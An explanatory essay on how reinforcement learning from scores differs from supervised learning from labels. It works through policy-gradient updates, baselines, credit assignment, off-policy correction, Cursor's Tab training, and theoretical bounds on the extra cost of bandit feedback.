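# Learning from scores and learning from correct answers: reinforcement learning, supervised learning and the systems people use

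## What is the difference between a correct answer and a score?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data, without a programmer writing out every rule. Two of its main forms, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, differ in the feedback the program gets as it learns. In supervised learning, the program gets the correct answer for each training example, while in reinforcement learning it makes an attempt and gets a score, which is a number that rates the attempt. News feeds, code assistants and chatbots use some mixture of the two.

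Whether a designer can use correct answers or scores depends largely on what people can supply. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, the computer scientists Barto and Dietterich point out that most people can read handwriting but cannot explain how they do it, though they can supply any number of examples labeled with the right answer. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with playing chess at master level and running a national power grid, which almost no one can do. People can still tell a good attempt from a bad one at these tasks, so they can supply a score.

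### Learning from answers

A program can learn to read printed characters from training examples. Each example pairs an image, coded as a string of numbers, with the character it shows, which is one of the 95 printable ASCII characters. That character is the label, the answer the learner should reproduce. An example is written (x, y), and an unknown function f maps the input x to the output y. The learner has to build its own function, h, that gives the right outputs for images it has never seen.

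A loss function measures how far off h is. For categories the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities, such as the profit a bank can expect from a credit-card applicant, it is the squared difference, (y − h(x))². The learner should make the loss small on average over the inputs it will meet, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones:

expected loss = Σ D(x) · L(y, h(x))

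Here D(x) is the probability of meeting input x. Nobody knows D exactly, so the learner uses the average loss on its training examples instead. This can lead to overfitting, where a very complicated h matches every training example but does badly on new ones. To reduce this risk, designers give up some accuracy on the training set to get a simpler function.

In this set-up, the examples come from a fixed source that the learner does not influence, and each example's label is the same whatever the learner guesses.

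### Learning from scores

Barto and Dietterich describe a task without labels. A mobile phone user in an unfamiliar place with poor coverage walks about, watching the signal indicator, until the reception is good enough or the user gives up. Each reading gives the signal strength where the user is standing, but not the location of a better spot or the direction to walk in. The user has to walk to the far side of the car park to find out whether reception is better there.

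Formally, the task is to find the place x where an unknown function R(x), the signal strength, is highest. The learner has neither R nor a list of good places. It can only pick an x and observe R(x). So it chooses its own data, unlike the character reader, and it doesn't need to predict the signal everywhere, since one very good spot is enough. We can also define a loss here, called regret, which is the signal at the best spot minus the signal at the chosen one. But computing regret requires knowing the best spot, which is what the user is trying to find.

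On Barto and Dietterich's account, this search becomes learning when the user remembers long-term which places worked. To make another call, the user goes straight back to the place that worked before, and over time they come to know good spots in the areas they visit often. The search gets shorter with experience and may disappear.

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from scores in general terms, as a loop. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the current state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A negative reward is a punishment. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state, and it learns by adjusting the policy to get more reward over time. The reward may come late. A chess program typically gets zero after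 every move until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. After a win, it has to work out which of its moves earned the reward. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

### What a score leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, treats the kind of feedback as the most important difference between reinforcement learning and other kinds of learning. Instructive feedback gives the correct output regardless of what the learner did, while evaluative feedback scores the learner's output without giving a better one.

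Suppose the character reader mistakes a handwritten 7 for a 1. Instructive feedback gives it the correct answer, "7", whatever it guessed. Evaluative feedback gives it a score of 0, which rules out 1 but leaves 94 other candidates.

*Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) distinguishes supervised learning from trial and error, which can look similar because in both the learner makes a guess, receives a number and adjusts itself. In supervised learning, a neural network's error is calculated from a target, so it shows whether each output was too high or too low, and by how much. A score gives at best the size of that error, without its direction. An archer who learns only that the arrow landed 20 centimetres from the centre doesn't know which way to aim next.

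A designer who knows exactly what the right result looks like cannot always supply labels, because they may not know which outputs would produce it. *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control* (Barto, 2003) describes a 1993 experiment in which Lipitkas and colleagues trained a neural network to move the hand of a simulated arm from a starting point to a target. The network controlled the arm through six numbers, which set the turning forces at the joints. The researchers knew where the hand should end up, but they could not label the network's output because they did not know which six numbers would take the hand there. Instead, they gave each movement a score of 1 if the hand reached the target and stopped, and a lower score the further away it finished or the faster it was moving as it went by. After a few thousand movements the network could reach with reasonable accuracy, even between points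 it had not practised on. Supervised learning is also possible here, using a model of the arm that translates errors in the hand's position into errors in the six numbers. Barto judges the reinforcement learning approach simpler but usually slower.

Scores are also relative. A person looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on reaching the name, but a person looking for the best phone signal has to compare one spot with another. Barto and Dietterich conclude that a learner has to examine the worse alternative to know that it is worse, and they call this a logical necessity. That is right as long as the learner doesn't know the highest possible score. If a program passes every test in a fixed set, the search can end, because no other program can score higher on that set. Phone signals have no such maximum, and neither do most of the things people value in an article or a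 piece of advice.

A learner that gets only scores has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their reward. Sutton and Barto show what happens without exploration in a simulation of 2,000 small problems, each with ten possible actions whose rewards vary randomly around a fixed average. A "greedy" learner, which always took the action with the best record so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best action had given low rewards on its first trials, and the learner never went back to it. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. Learners that occasionally chose at random did better in the end, but the random choices also limited them. One that chose at random a tenth of the time could never pick the best action in more than 91% of steps, even after identifying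 it, because it kept trying the others. These are toy problems, but in other problems too, a learner can abandon a good action after a few unlucky results and never discover that it is good.

Problems of this type are called "bandit" problems, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Bandit feedback evaluates only the chosen action and gives no information about the others. Sutton and Barto give the example of a doctor who chooses between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. The doctor learns whether each patient survives on the chosen treatment, but not how that patient would have done on another.

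### Can one be turned into the other?

Barto and Dietterich ask whether supervised and reinforcement tasks are deeply different or just two ways of writing down the same problem. A designer can easily turn any supervised task into a reinforcement task by hiding the labels and giving a larger reward for a smaller loss. They add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to, since the new task is harder.

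One reason, now familiar, is that a correct answer may exist for the end point but not for the route to it, as in the arm experiment. A chatbot's developers may have the final number for thousands of mathematics problems, but no labels for the pages of working that lead to it. So they let the model produce its own working, compare the last line with the known solution, and reward a match.

In the other direction, Barto and Dietterich hold that no general conversion exists. A record of rewards received does not contain the correct action, and the tasks have different goals, since supervised learning tries to reproduce a whole function while reinforcement learning tries to find its highest point. A learner can still use supervised learning to fit a function h to pairs of actions and rewards, then look for the action at which h is highest. h can be wrong nearly everywhere as long as its peak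 is in the right place, and a sensible requirement is that it rank actions in the same order as their true rewards. Small average error, the usual goal of supervised learning, is then the wrong goal, and the method is no longer plain supervised learning.

Their argument gets stronger when one action affects the next situation. A program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver is trained only on the positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later it makes a slight mistake and puts its right wheels over the edge of the road, where the expert never was, so it has no example to follow. Even a program that is right 99.99% of the time on the expert's positions could crash this way. A reinforcement learner would run off the road during training, receive a large punishment, and learn to keep away from the edge.

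This is a worst case, and Barto and Dietterich mention a remedy that still uses labels. The ALVINN project, an early self-driving system, generated artificial examples of a car far off the road, labeled with the right steering. That works when somebody can calculate the right steering for a situation nobody has driven in. Barto and Dietterich also concede that researchers disagree about where the boundary between the two fields lies, and that newer methods can blur it. I think a narrower distinction still holds. A score alone does not contain the answer, and the learner has to get the missing information by acting.

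### A teacher and a critic

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described learning from consequences in his "law of effect". An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Early builders of neural networks borrowed this language of reward and punishment, but according to Sutton and Barto, several of them were building supervised systems.

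Bernard Widrow, one of those builders, later made a system that did learn from scores. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) had it play blackjack with no prior knowledge of the game or even of its objective. After a win, they rewarded its decisions by adjusting the system as though each one had been the desired response. After a loss, they punished its decisions. Its play came close to the best known strategy. They called the method "learning with a critic", rather than with a teacher, and Sutton and Barto draw much the same contrast between evaluation and instruction. The blackjack player in effect made its own labels out of wins. Many of those labels must have been wrong, since a player can win a hand after a poor decision, and good decisions lead to better results reliably only over many games.

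### Whether the feedback measures the right thing

The quality of feedback is separate from its form, which can be an answer or a score. Ground truth is a label or score that records the thing of interest. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the one that matters. Both supervised and reinforcement learners train on ground truth in some cases and on proxies in others.

| | An answer (label) | A score (reward) |
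|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | The profit a bank made on a past cardholder | A program passes its tests, as far as the tests reach |
| **Proxy** | A click, where the aim is to predict what readers value | A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply |

The bank's case is the clearest. If the bank wants to predict profit, the profit it made on an earlier customer is the correct answer for that customer. But the bank has these figures only for applicants it accepted.

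A news site can train a model to predict which headlines a reader will click, using its logs to label every headline it showed. The labels accurately record clicks, but they are a proxy for which articles readers found worth reading, because people click on misleading headlines and close the page ten seconds later.

When a code assistant writes a program and a computer runs tests on it, nobody has to supply a correct program. The reward depends on whether the code does what the tests require, which is a large part of what the user wants. The reward is ground truth only for the cases the tests cover, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody thought of. A thumbs-up is less reliable. It rates the reply the user saw without supplying a better one, and a user who asked because they didn't know the answer often can't judge whether the reply was correct.

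Where a signal belongs in the table depends on how it is used. For an advertiser who pays by the click, a click is ground truth. The same click is a reward rather than a label when the system chooses which headline to show and finds out only how that headline performed.

Labels from people can be wrong too. Barto and Dietterich allow for this in their definition of supervised learning, where the output may be the true value plus random noise, as with a human judge who makes occasional errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors that the judges share do not. If most of them mistake sarcasm for sincerity, a learner that reproduces their labels will make the same mistake, and its measured loss will still be low.

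### How a chatbot is trained

Chatbot developers use both forms of feedback, usually in three stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of writing, where the label is whatever the writer actually put there. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the network example requests with good answers and train it to reproduce those answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, each answer gets a score, and a method called policy gradient makes answers more or less probable in proportion to their reward. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a run of tests. A poem or a piece of advice can't be checked this way, so developers often use a reward model, which they train by supervised learning to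 predict the score a person would give. People's judgements serve as labels for the reward model, and its predictions serve as rewards for the chatbot, so a mistake the judges share can pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

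## How does a system learn from a score alone?

The policy gradient methods that developers use to train chatbots grew out of a rule that Williams (1992) gave in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. An example with three headlines, small enough to work through by hand, shows how the rule differs from learning with labels.

A news site has three possible headlines for a story: A, B and C. Its policy keeps one number for each, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

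π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b)

Here H(a) is the logit of headline a, and the sum runs over all three headlines. Raising one logit makes that headline more probable and the other two less probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit changes nothing. The probabilities are currently 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and B is the right choice.

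### The update from a label

If an editor supplies the label "B", supervised learning adjusts the logits to raise the logarithm of B's probability. The slope of that logarithm is 1 − π(B) for B's own logit and −π(a) for each of the others, so the logits of A, B and C move by

(−0.5, +0.7, −0.2)

or by some small fraction of this, which the designer sets as the step size. With a step size of 1, much larger than real systems use, B goes from 0.30 to 0.56 in one update. Language models learn from text in the same way, except that they choose among many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of three headlines. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) writes out the slope for that case, and it is again the target minus the current probabilities.

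### The update from a score

Now take the editor away. The site shows one headline and gets a reward of 1 if it was B and 0 if it wasn't. It should adjust its logits to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ π(x) · q(x)

where q(x) is the average reward for showing headline x. To find out how J changes with the logit of headline a, we need to know how each probability changes with it. Sutton and Barto derive this from the formula for π:

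slope of π(x) = π(x) · (1[x = a] − π(a))

The bracket 1[x = a] equals 1 if x and a are the same headline and 0 otherwise. Putting this into J gives

slope of J = Σ π(x) · q(x) · (1[x = a] − π(a))

The learner can't compute this sum directly, because it doesn't know q. But every term contains π(x), which is the probability that the learner itself will pick x. The sum is therefore an average over the learner's own choices, and it can estimate an average by sampling. It picks a headline x, observes the reward R, and moves each logit by

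step size · R · (1[x = a] − π(a))

This is the label's update with two changes. The learner's own choice stands where the label stood, and the reward multiplies the whole thing.

With a step size of 1, the site changes its logits by (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2) when it shows B, just as it would if an editor had supplied the label. When it shows A or C, the reward is 0 and the logits don't change. It shows B 30% of the time, so the average change is (−0.15, +0.21, −0.06). This is in the same direction as the change from the label but only 0.3 times as large, because the other 70% of trials change nothing. If B had started with a probability of 0.001, the site would have needed 1,000 trials on average to get its first reward.

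Williams proved the general version, for any network that chooses its outputs at random with probabilities that depend smoothly on its weights. He called the rule REINFORCE, short for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a chosen constant, and the characteristic eligibility is the slope of the logarithm of the chosen output's probability. He showed that if all the weights share one step size, the average update equals that step size times the slope of the expected reward. The average update is therefore in a direction that increases the expected reward, though a single update may not be.

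A supervised training program needs only a small change to learn from a score. Lambert walks through the code in *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models. The program computes the log probability of the text the model produced, as it would for text written by a person, and multiplies it by the reward minus an average. Standard software handles the remaining steps.

### Subtracting a baseline

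A reward of 1 means little until we know what the other actions earn. If all three headlines earned 1, the site would have no reason to prefer any of them, yet the rule above would still raise the probability of whichever one it had just shown. These changes would cancel out on average, but only after many trials. Learning systems therefore usually subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average reward so far, so that an action becomes more likely if its reward beats the average and less likely if it falls below.

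The site's average reward is 0.3. Subtracting it gives these moves:

| Headline shown | Chance | Reward − 0.3 | Move of A | Move of B | Move of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.35 | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.24 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |

The average update is the same as before. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on which headline the site picked, because the bracket (1[x = a] − π(a)) averages to π(a) − π(a) = 0, so multiplying it by the baseline also gives an average of zero. Sutton and Barto note that even a baseline of 1,000 would not change the average update.

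The baseline does reduce the noise. In this example, the variance of a single update, summed over the three logits, falls from about 0.16 to 0.08. Sutton and Barto tested the effect on their ten-action problems after shifting the rewards to centre on 4 instead of 0. The learner adapted to the new level at once when it had a baseline, but did much worse without one. Williams found no theoretical reason to choose one baseline over another, but reported that an adaptive baseline often sped up learning greatly in experiments.

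With a baseline, the site also learns something from failure. After A fails, its logit drops by 0.15, and B and C rise by 0.09 and 0.06, matching the 3 to 2 ratio of their current probabilities. The update doesn't identify B as the right answer; B gains more than C only because the site was already more likely to show it. In the bottom row, where C fails, A gains more than B, although A is also wrong. With a step size of 1, A's probability would go from 0.50 to 0.54 and B's only from 0.30 to 0.31. The site recovers because it shows A more often than C, and so penalises A more often too.

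### Exploration and early commitment

A policy gradient learner explores because it chooses actions at random. It needs no separate rule for trying actions that look bad, as long as they still have some probability of being chosen. But each success makes its choices less random, so it can stop exploring too soon.

Williams describes a simple learner that chooses between two actions, making an action more probable when it succeeds and changing nothing when it fails. The learner always ends up repeating a single action. On average it moves towards the better action, but there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one, because an early run of luck makes the worse action more probable and so gives it more chances to succeed, while its failures never make it less probable. Williams compares this to a random walk that drifts towards one of two absorbing barriers but can still end at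 the other. He conjectured that the risk of settling on the worse action is "typically comfortably small" for more sophisticated versions of the learner.

Some of his learners controlled how widely they searched. They drew a number from a bell curve and adjusted the curve's centre and width. The curve narrowed when a number near the centre gave a good result and widened when a number far from the centre did.

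Language models can also commit early. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem and scoring each one 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. They trained one copy of each model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. Before this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 63.2% of the test problems on a single attempt. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 74.1%, and training on wrong answers alone raised it to 75.7%. A standard method using both reached 76.6%.

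The two copies differed more when they had 256 attempts at each problem. The original model and the copy that had learned only from failures each solved 96.9% of the problems at least once, while the copy that had learned only from successes solved 91.2%. That last copy had become more reliable on the solutions it found early but had lost others that the original model could still find.

This gap is odd because the two schemes are nearly the same in theory. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update. The gap probably comes from the conditions of real training, which uses only eight sampled answers per problem and updates the model several times on each batch. Under those conditions, rewarding a correct answer that the model happens to sample makes that answer more likely and the correct answers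 it didn't sample less likely. Punishing a wrong answer makes all the unsampled answers more likely, and the punishment stops once the model no longer fails.

Zhu and colleagues' result depends on the models already being good at mathematics. *ExPO* (2025) cautions that punishment alone is ineffective unless the model already gives the right answer a high probability. This fits the headline example, where A's failure raised B's probability in proportion to the probability B already had. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that negative updates tend to shift probability towards the answers that are already most likely, as when C's failure helped A. This is harmless when those answers are mostly right. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by using both successes and failures, with successes given a tenth of the weight of failures.

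### Which step earned the reward?

So far, each choice has received its own reward. When a chatbot writes a 400-token solution to a mathematics problem and is scored only at the end, the learner also faces Minsky's credit-assignment problem, which is to determine how much each of the 400 choices contributed to the score.

Williams extended his rule to this case by having the learner add up the slopes for every step and multiply the total by the final reward minus the baseline. As with Widrow's blackjack player, the learner reinforces every step after a success and punishes every step after a failure, whether or not the step itself was good.

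It works because of the same cancellation that makes baselines harmless. A step that has no effect on the outcome turns up in successes and failures alike, so over many attempts its credit and blame average to zero. A step that helps turns up more often in successes, so on average it gets more credit than blame. Until the averages settle, the irrelevant steps add noise, and a long attempt has many of them. Williams called the method generally very slow and found this version "especially slow".

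Zhu and colleagues also gave every token in an answer the same reward. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) gives two examples of answers this punishes, one nearly correct and the other correct but in the wrong format. In both cases the model became less likely to produce reasoning it should have kept. Adjusting the penalty token by token could improve results.

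When rewards arrive during an attempt as well as at the end, the learner can credit each step only with the rewards that came after it, since a step can't affect what has already happened. This improves learning and takes almost no extra computation.

A more powerful approach is to train a second predictor, called a value function, to estimate the eventual reward from any given state. If a chess program's estimate of its chances drops from 60% to 30% after a move, the program can penalize that move immediately, even if the game lasts another hour. No teacher supplies correct estimates to train the value function on, so the temporal-difference methods that Barto and Dietterich describe train it on its own later estimates. A position that leads to a bad one then gets a lower estimate too. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program trained this way, played some positions well enough that human experts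 changed how they played them.

Developers of language models choose between these approaches partly by the computing resources they need. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, uses a value function to give each token its own credit. Lambert calculates that for a model with 7 billion parameters, a typical PPO set-up holds four models of that size in memory, which takes about 56 gigabytes before counting the memory used for training itself. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has no value function and instead samples several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average is a good baseline, but every token in an answer gets the same weight.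 If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### Learning from old logs

All of these updates assume that the learner's current policy made the choices. A company usually also has a large log of what an older policy showed people and how they responded. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) treats such logs, which hold only bandit feedback, as an incomplete record.

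The log can also be misleading if the older policy showed a headline to some groups of readers more than others. For example, a site might have 1,000 sports fans and 1,000 other readers, and show a headline to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. If fans click on it 10% of the time and others 2%, the log will have 90 clicks from 900 fans and 2 clicks from 100 others, a click rate of 9.2%. If the site showed the headline to everyone, the rate would be 6%.

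Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by dividing each logged outcome by the old policy's probability of taking that action. A click from a fan counts as 1/0.9, and a click from another reader counts as 1/0.1, or 10, because it also represents nine similar readers who never saw the headline. The total is 90/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 120 clicks from 2,000 readers, which is the correct 6%. To evaluate a new policy that doesn't always show the headline, the site also multiplies each outcome by the new policy's probability of showing it.

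The weights are right on average, but they can be very large. If the old policy had shown the headline to only one in a thousand of the other readers, the log would typically contain one such reader, whose click would count as 1,000. About 49 times in 50, that reader doesn't click and the estimate is 5%. If the reader does click, the estimate jumps to 55%. These estimates average to 6%, but no single log gives good reason to trust the estimate. In general, an outcome with probability p gets a weight of 1/p, so the average of the squared weights is p · (1/p)² = 1/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. If p is zero, the log contains no information about the action, and no weighting can recover it.

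*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) describes the usual remedy, capping the weights. With a cap of 100, the lucky click takes the estimate to 10% instead of 55%, but the average estimate falls to 5.1%. The cap therefore removes most of the noise and adds a bias against actions that the site rarely tried. Swaminathan and Joachims's method, described in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), also penalises policies whose estimates have high variance, so a policy with a steady record can rank above one whose apparent success depends on a few heavily weighted clicks.

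PPO and GRPO use a mild form of the same correction. They reuse a batch of answers for several updates, weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In PPO, the update stops pushing this ratio further from 1 once it is more than 10% or 20% away. According to Lambert, developers typically go through a batch two to six times, after which the policy has changed too much for the old answers to be useful.

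### Cursor's code completion

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, Jain, Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov describe how the company trains the model behind this feature by policy gradient on users' responses to its suggestions. They explain that the problem was unwanted suggestions, which interrupt people as they code. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer is about to do, and it should then show nothing.

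One solution is to use supervised learning to train a separate model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. The editor then hides the suggestion if the chance is low. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022 found a similar filter that computed a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jain and his co-authors think this filter predicted acceptance, but they could not confirm it.

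Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to stop making bad suggestions. In the company's simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The threshold is the designer's choice, and rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would put it at 10%.

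The update rule teaches the model when to show a suggestion without anyone calculating p. If the model shows its suggestion with probability 0.8 and shows nothing with probability 0.2, the same arithmetic as for the headlines applies. An acceptance moves the logit for showing the suggestion by 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.15, and a rejection moves it by −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05. One acceptance therefore offsets three rejections, so the logit drifts up if users accept more than one suggestion in four and down if they accept fewer. Jain presumes that the model forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but the company leaves that to the training process. The company's actual reward is more complicated, and also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

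Cursor trains Tab on on-policy data, meaning suggestions from the same version of the model that it is updating. Probability weights can correct for older data, though they add noise, so Jain's statement that the method only works with on-policy data is too strong as a general claim. But Cursor has little reason to use older data, because it can put a new version in front of users, collect their responses and be ready for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in each cycle. Few developers could copy this, and according to Jain most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid labelers' work and release a new model every few months.

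Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate, but it doesn't give the accept rate itself or the details of the comparison. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, users accept about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement would then be almost entirely that programmers see fewer suggestions they reject.

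## What does it cost to learn from scores?

A learner usually needs far more scores than labels to reach the same accuracy, and few products supply scores as quickly as Cursor's does. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures the difference between the two kinds of feedback in bits.

### Counting the bits

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a rare event carries more than a common one. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, the label carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

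Now suppose the learner guesses at random and finds out only whether the guess was right. "Right" identifies the answer, so it also carries 10 bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 guesses. "Wrong" rules out a single candidate and carries log₂(1,024/1,023), or 0.0014 bits. On average the verdict carries

(1/1,024) · 10 + (1,023/1,024) · 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

The label therefore carries about 900 times as much.

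The gap in information between a label and a score narrows as the learner improves. Suppose the learner's best guess has probability p of being right, and the other 1,023 answers are equally likely. A score shows only whether that guess is right, while a label also gives the right answer when the guess is wrong. The label therefore carries, on average, (1 − p) · log₂ 1,023 more bits than the score.

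| Chance that the best guess is right | Bits in the label | Bits in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

A right-or-wrong verdict gives the most information when the learner is right half the time. As the learner improves past that point, the verdict and the label (the correct answer) both give less, because the learner has less left to find out. The label always gives at least as much information as the verdict. They give the same amount only when two candidate answers remain, because ruling out one then leaves the other.

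Most of the loss comes from testing one answer at a time rather than from the yes-or-no form of the feedback. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, give the example of an infection that any of K species of bacteria could have caused. If each drug works against a known group of species, a treatment tests the whole group at once. With 1,024 species, ten tests that each halve the candidates would identify the species responsible, while testing one species at a time would take about 512 tests on average. They prove that the number of examples a learner needs depends on how well the available questions separate the labels it still has to tell apart.

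### The Banditron

*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) describes a classifier that is told only whether each of its predictions was right. The work was motivated by web advertising, where a system sees whether users click the advertisements it shows but not whether they would have clicked others.

Their algorithm, the Banditron, adapts the much older Perceptron. To sort news articles into K topics, the Perceptron represents each article as a list of numbers, x, which records the words in it. It also keeps a list of weights for each topic, one per word. For each topic, it multiplies each number in x by the topic's weight for that word and adds up the results. It then predicts the topic with the highest total. It changes the weights only after a mistake, adding x to the weights of the correct topic and subtracting x from the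 weights of the topic it predicted.

Without labels, the Perceptron would not know which topic's weights to raise after a mistake. The Banditron gets round this by sometimes guessing at random:

1. It finds the topic with the highest total, which is its best guess.
2. With probability 1 − γ it predicts that topic. With probability γ, the exploration rate, it picks one of the K topics at random.
3. It learns whether the prediction was right.
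4. It subtracts x from the weights of its best guess. If the prediction was right, it also adds x/P to the weights of the predicted topic, where P is the probability it had of making that prediction.

With four topics and γ = 0.05, the Banditron picks each topic other than its best guess with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125, or once in 80 rounds on average. If the best guess is wrong, it adds 80x to the right topic's weights whenever it picks that topic. The average addition is therefore x, which is what the Perceptron adds when it has the label. This scaling is the same correction as inverse propensity scoring, which section 2 applied to old logs. If the best guess is right, the additions and subtractions cancel on average, so the average update again matches the Perceptron's.

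The Banditron's average update matches the Perceptron's, but its individual updates are much noisier. After a wrong best guess, the average squared size of its update is 1 + K/γ, or 81, times the squared size of x, compared with 2 times for the Perceptron. Raising γ reduces this noise but makes the Banditron predict topics at random more often.

Kakade and colleagues tested the Perceptron and the Banditron on 673,768 Reuters articles with four topics. The Perceptron's final error rate was 5.3% and the Banditron's was 16.3%. The Banditron guessed at random on 5% of articles, and a random guess among four topics is wrong three times in four, so these guesses could account for up to 3.75 percentage points of the gap. The rest must come from slower learning. On a million artificial documents that some set of weights could classify perfectly, a hundredfold increase in examples cut the Perceptron's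 error rate by a factor of about 100 and the Banditron's by a factor of only about 13.

### How large the price has to be

A better algorithm than the Banditron might pay less. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, looked for the limits that apply to every algorithm. They took a class of rules, each of which assigns one of K labels to every input, and compared the fewest mistakes that any learner can guarantee with each kind of feedback. If some rule in the class makes no mistakes at all, then

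mistakes with verdicts / mistakes with labels ≤ 8K log K

The ratio does reach this order for some classes. Suppose the answer for one input gives no clue about the others. A learner with labels then makes at most one mistake per input, while a learner with verdicts has to try the candidates one by one and makes (K − 1)/2 mistakes per input on average, or about 512 when K is 1,024. *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* shows that the logarithmic factor is also unavoidable for learners that make no random choices, so their worst-case ratio is of order K log K.

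When no rule in the class is perfect, Daniely and Halbertal count only the mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule. The ratio is then at most about √K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Even that smaller price can nearly vanish over time, as Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found. Let N be the number of rules in the class and T the number of predictions so far. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the best guarantees on extra mistakes are

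with labels: √T

with verdicts: the smaller of N + √T and √(K · T · log N)

With 100 rules and 1,000 possible labels, a learner that gets only verdicts makes about 200 extra mistakes in 10,000 predictions, twice as many as a learner that sees the correct labels. After a million predictions, the figures are 1,100 and 1,000. N is added only once, while √T keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger. This is possible because each input has only one right label, or at most a few, whereas in other bandit problems any number of actions might earn high rewards.

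The condition is that N stays below roughly √(KT). For larger classes, Erez and colleagues prove that the factor of √K remains. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, so this result gives no reason to expect a chatbot to learn efficiently from verdicts.

Their second paper, *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024), drops the count of mistakes along the way and judges only the final rule. The learner must find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class, with a probability of failure no greater than δ. Apart from constants, the numbers of examples that suffice are

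with labels: (1/ε²) · log(N/δ)

with verdicts: (K⁹ + 1/ε²) · log(N/δ)

As ε shrinks, 1/ε² outgrows K⁹, and learning from scores takes nearly the same number of examples as learning from correct answers. But K⁹ is a billion for only ten labels, so by this formula the gap disappears only when ε is below about 0.00003. The formula is a guarantee, and a better algorithm or proof might lower it.

Oddly, the need for extra examples when learning from scores does not disappear in the easier case, where the class contains a perfect rule. A learner with labels then needs only about 1/ε examples, compared with 1/ε² when it has to tell an imperfect best rule from close rivals. Finding the labels by guessing adds about K/ε examples in the worst case. That is small next to 1/ε² once ε is small, but it is still K times 1/ε.

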